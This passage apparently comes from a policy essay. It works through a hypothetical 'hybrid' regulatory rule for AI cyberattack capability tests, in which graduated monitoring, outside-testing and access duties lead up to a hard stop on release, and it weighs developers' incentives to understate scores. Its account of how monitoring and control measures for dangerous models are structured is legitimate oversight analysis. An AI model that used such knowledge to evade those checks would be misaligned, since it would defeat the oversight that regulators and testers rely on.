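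Suppose a regulator applies a hybrid rule to cyberattacks. A test measures the share of 100 recently repaired, well-protected systems that a model can break into without human help. The regulator considers a true score of 40 per cent too dangerous for general release, and the test has a standard deviation of 5 points. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the earlier buffer calculation puts the stop at a measured score of about 32. The developer's duties start at a score of 12 and rise by 5 per cent of their maximum for each point above that. At the maximum, the developer monitors every session that uses coding tools, pays for 1,000 hours of outside testing and withholds the model's advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers. The rule covers access as well as testing because, as Toh and Jain point out, existing capability thresholds do little to control who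 may obtain a dangerous ability.

| Stage | Score | Sessions monitored | Outside testing | Customers allowed advanced cyber functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, during training | 10 | No extra duty | No extra duty | All |
| Later version, during training | 17 | 25% | 250 hours | 75% |
| Finished model, developer's test | 27 | 75% | 750 hours | 25% |
| Finished model, outside test | 29 | 85% | 850 hours | 15% |
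| After better elicitation | 34 | All | 1,000 hours | None, and no general release |

1. At a score of 10, the developer has no extra duties but must keep testing as training continues.
2. At 17, it starts monitoring its own staff's use of the model and hires outside testers. The access limits will apply only if it releases a model with this score.
3. The developer measures the finished model at 27, and outside testers measure it at 29. The rule uses the higher score. The disagreement costs the developer another 100 hours of testing and some customers' access, but neither side has to win an argument about whether the model is safe.
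4. During the extra hours, the testers find a better way to draw out the model's ability, and the score rises to 34. The stop applies, and the developer can't avoid it by paying more or by adding further hours of testing.
5. The developer can then improve the test. If more targets and repeated attempts halve the standard deviation to 2.5 points, the stop moves to about 36. If the score is still 34, the developer may release the model with all the rising duties at their maximum.
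6. If the score stays above the stop, outside testers can attack a version with safeguards. If they can't get its score above 12 after an amount of effort set in advance, the developer may offer that version on its own servers. It still may not publish the weights.

OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra in a broadly similar way. It tightened controls while the finding was uncertain and restricted functions after release, but it decided many of the steps as it went along. Under the hybrid, everyone would know the consequences of a score of 27 or 34 before anyone ran the test.

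The stop would still give developers a strong incentive to understate their scores. Suppose the rising duties cost $100 million at their maximum and losing the release costs another $200 million. A single gate that imposed both at once would raise the developer's costs by $300 million, while the hybrid's stop raises them by $200 million. In the step model, the range of true scores at which a developer would misreport is only about 18 per cent narrower under the hybrid. Developers with scores between 12 and 32 would also gain about $5 million for every point by which they understated their score. The case for the hybrid therefore rests on earlier protection and more outside testing, and much less on more honest reporting.

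The formula's arbitrary scale would also cause fewer problems here. Nobody knows whether the danger rises as much between scores of 12 and 22 as between 22 and 32, so the duties would sometimes be too strict or too lenient. But the regulator can correct a mistake in testing hours or monitoring at the next review, and the stop doesn't depend on the spacing between the scores below it.

The rising duties should provide protection as well as time. In Gan's scenario, fixed research shares that lengthen development from 18 to 30 months raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because dangerous models are in use for longer. That is a reason to require outside testing and monitoring, as this example does, rather than a set waiting period.

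Under California's law, a developer could already write such a rule into its own framework, but it could also change the rule later. A company with a score of 34 and a finished product would have a strong incentive to do so, so the stop would hold only if someone else had to approve the change.
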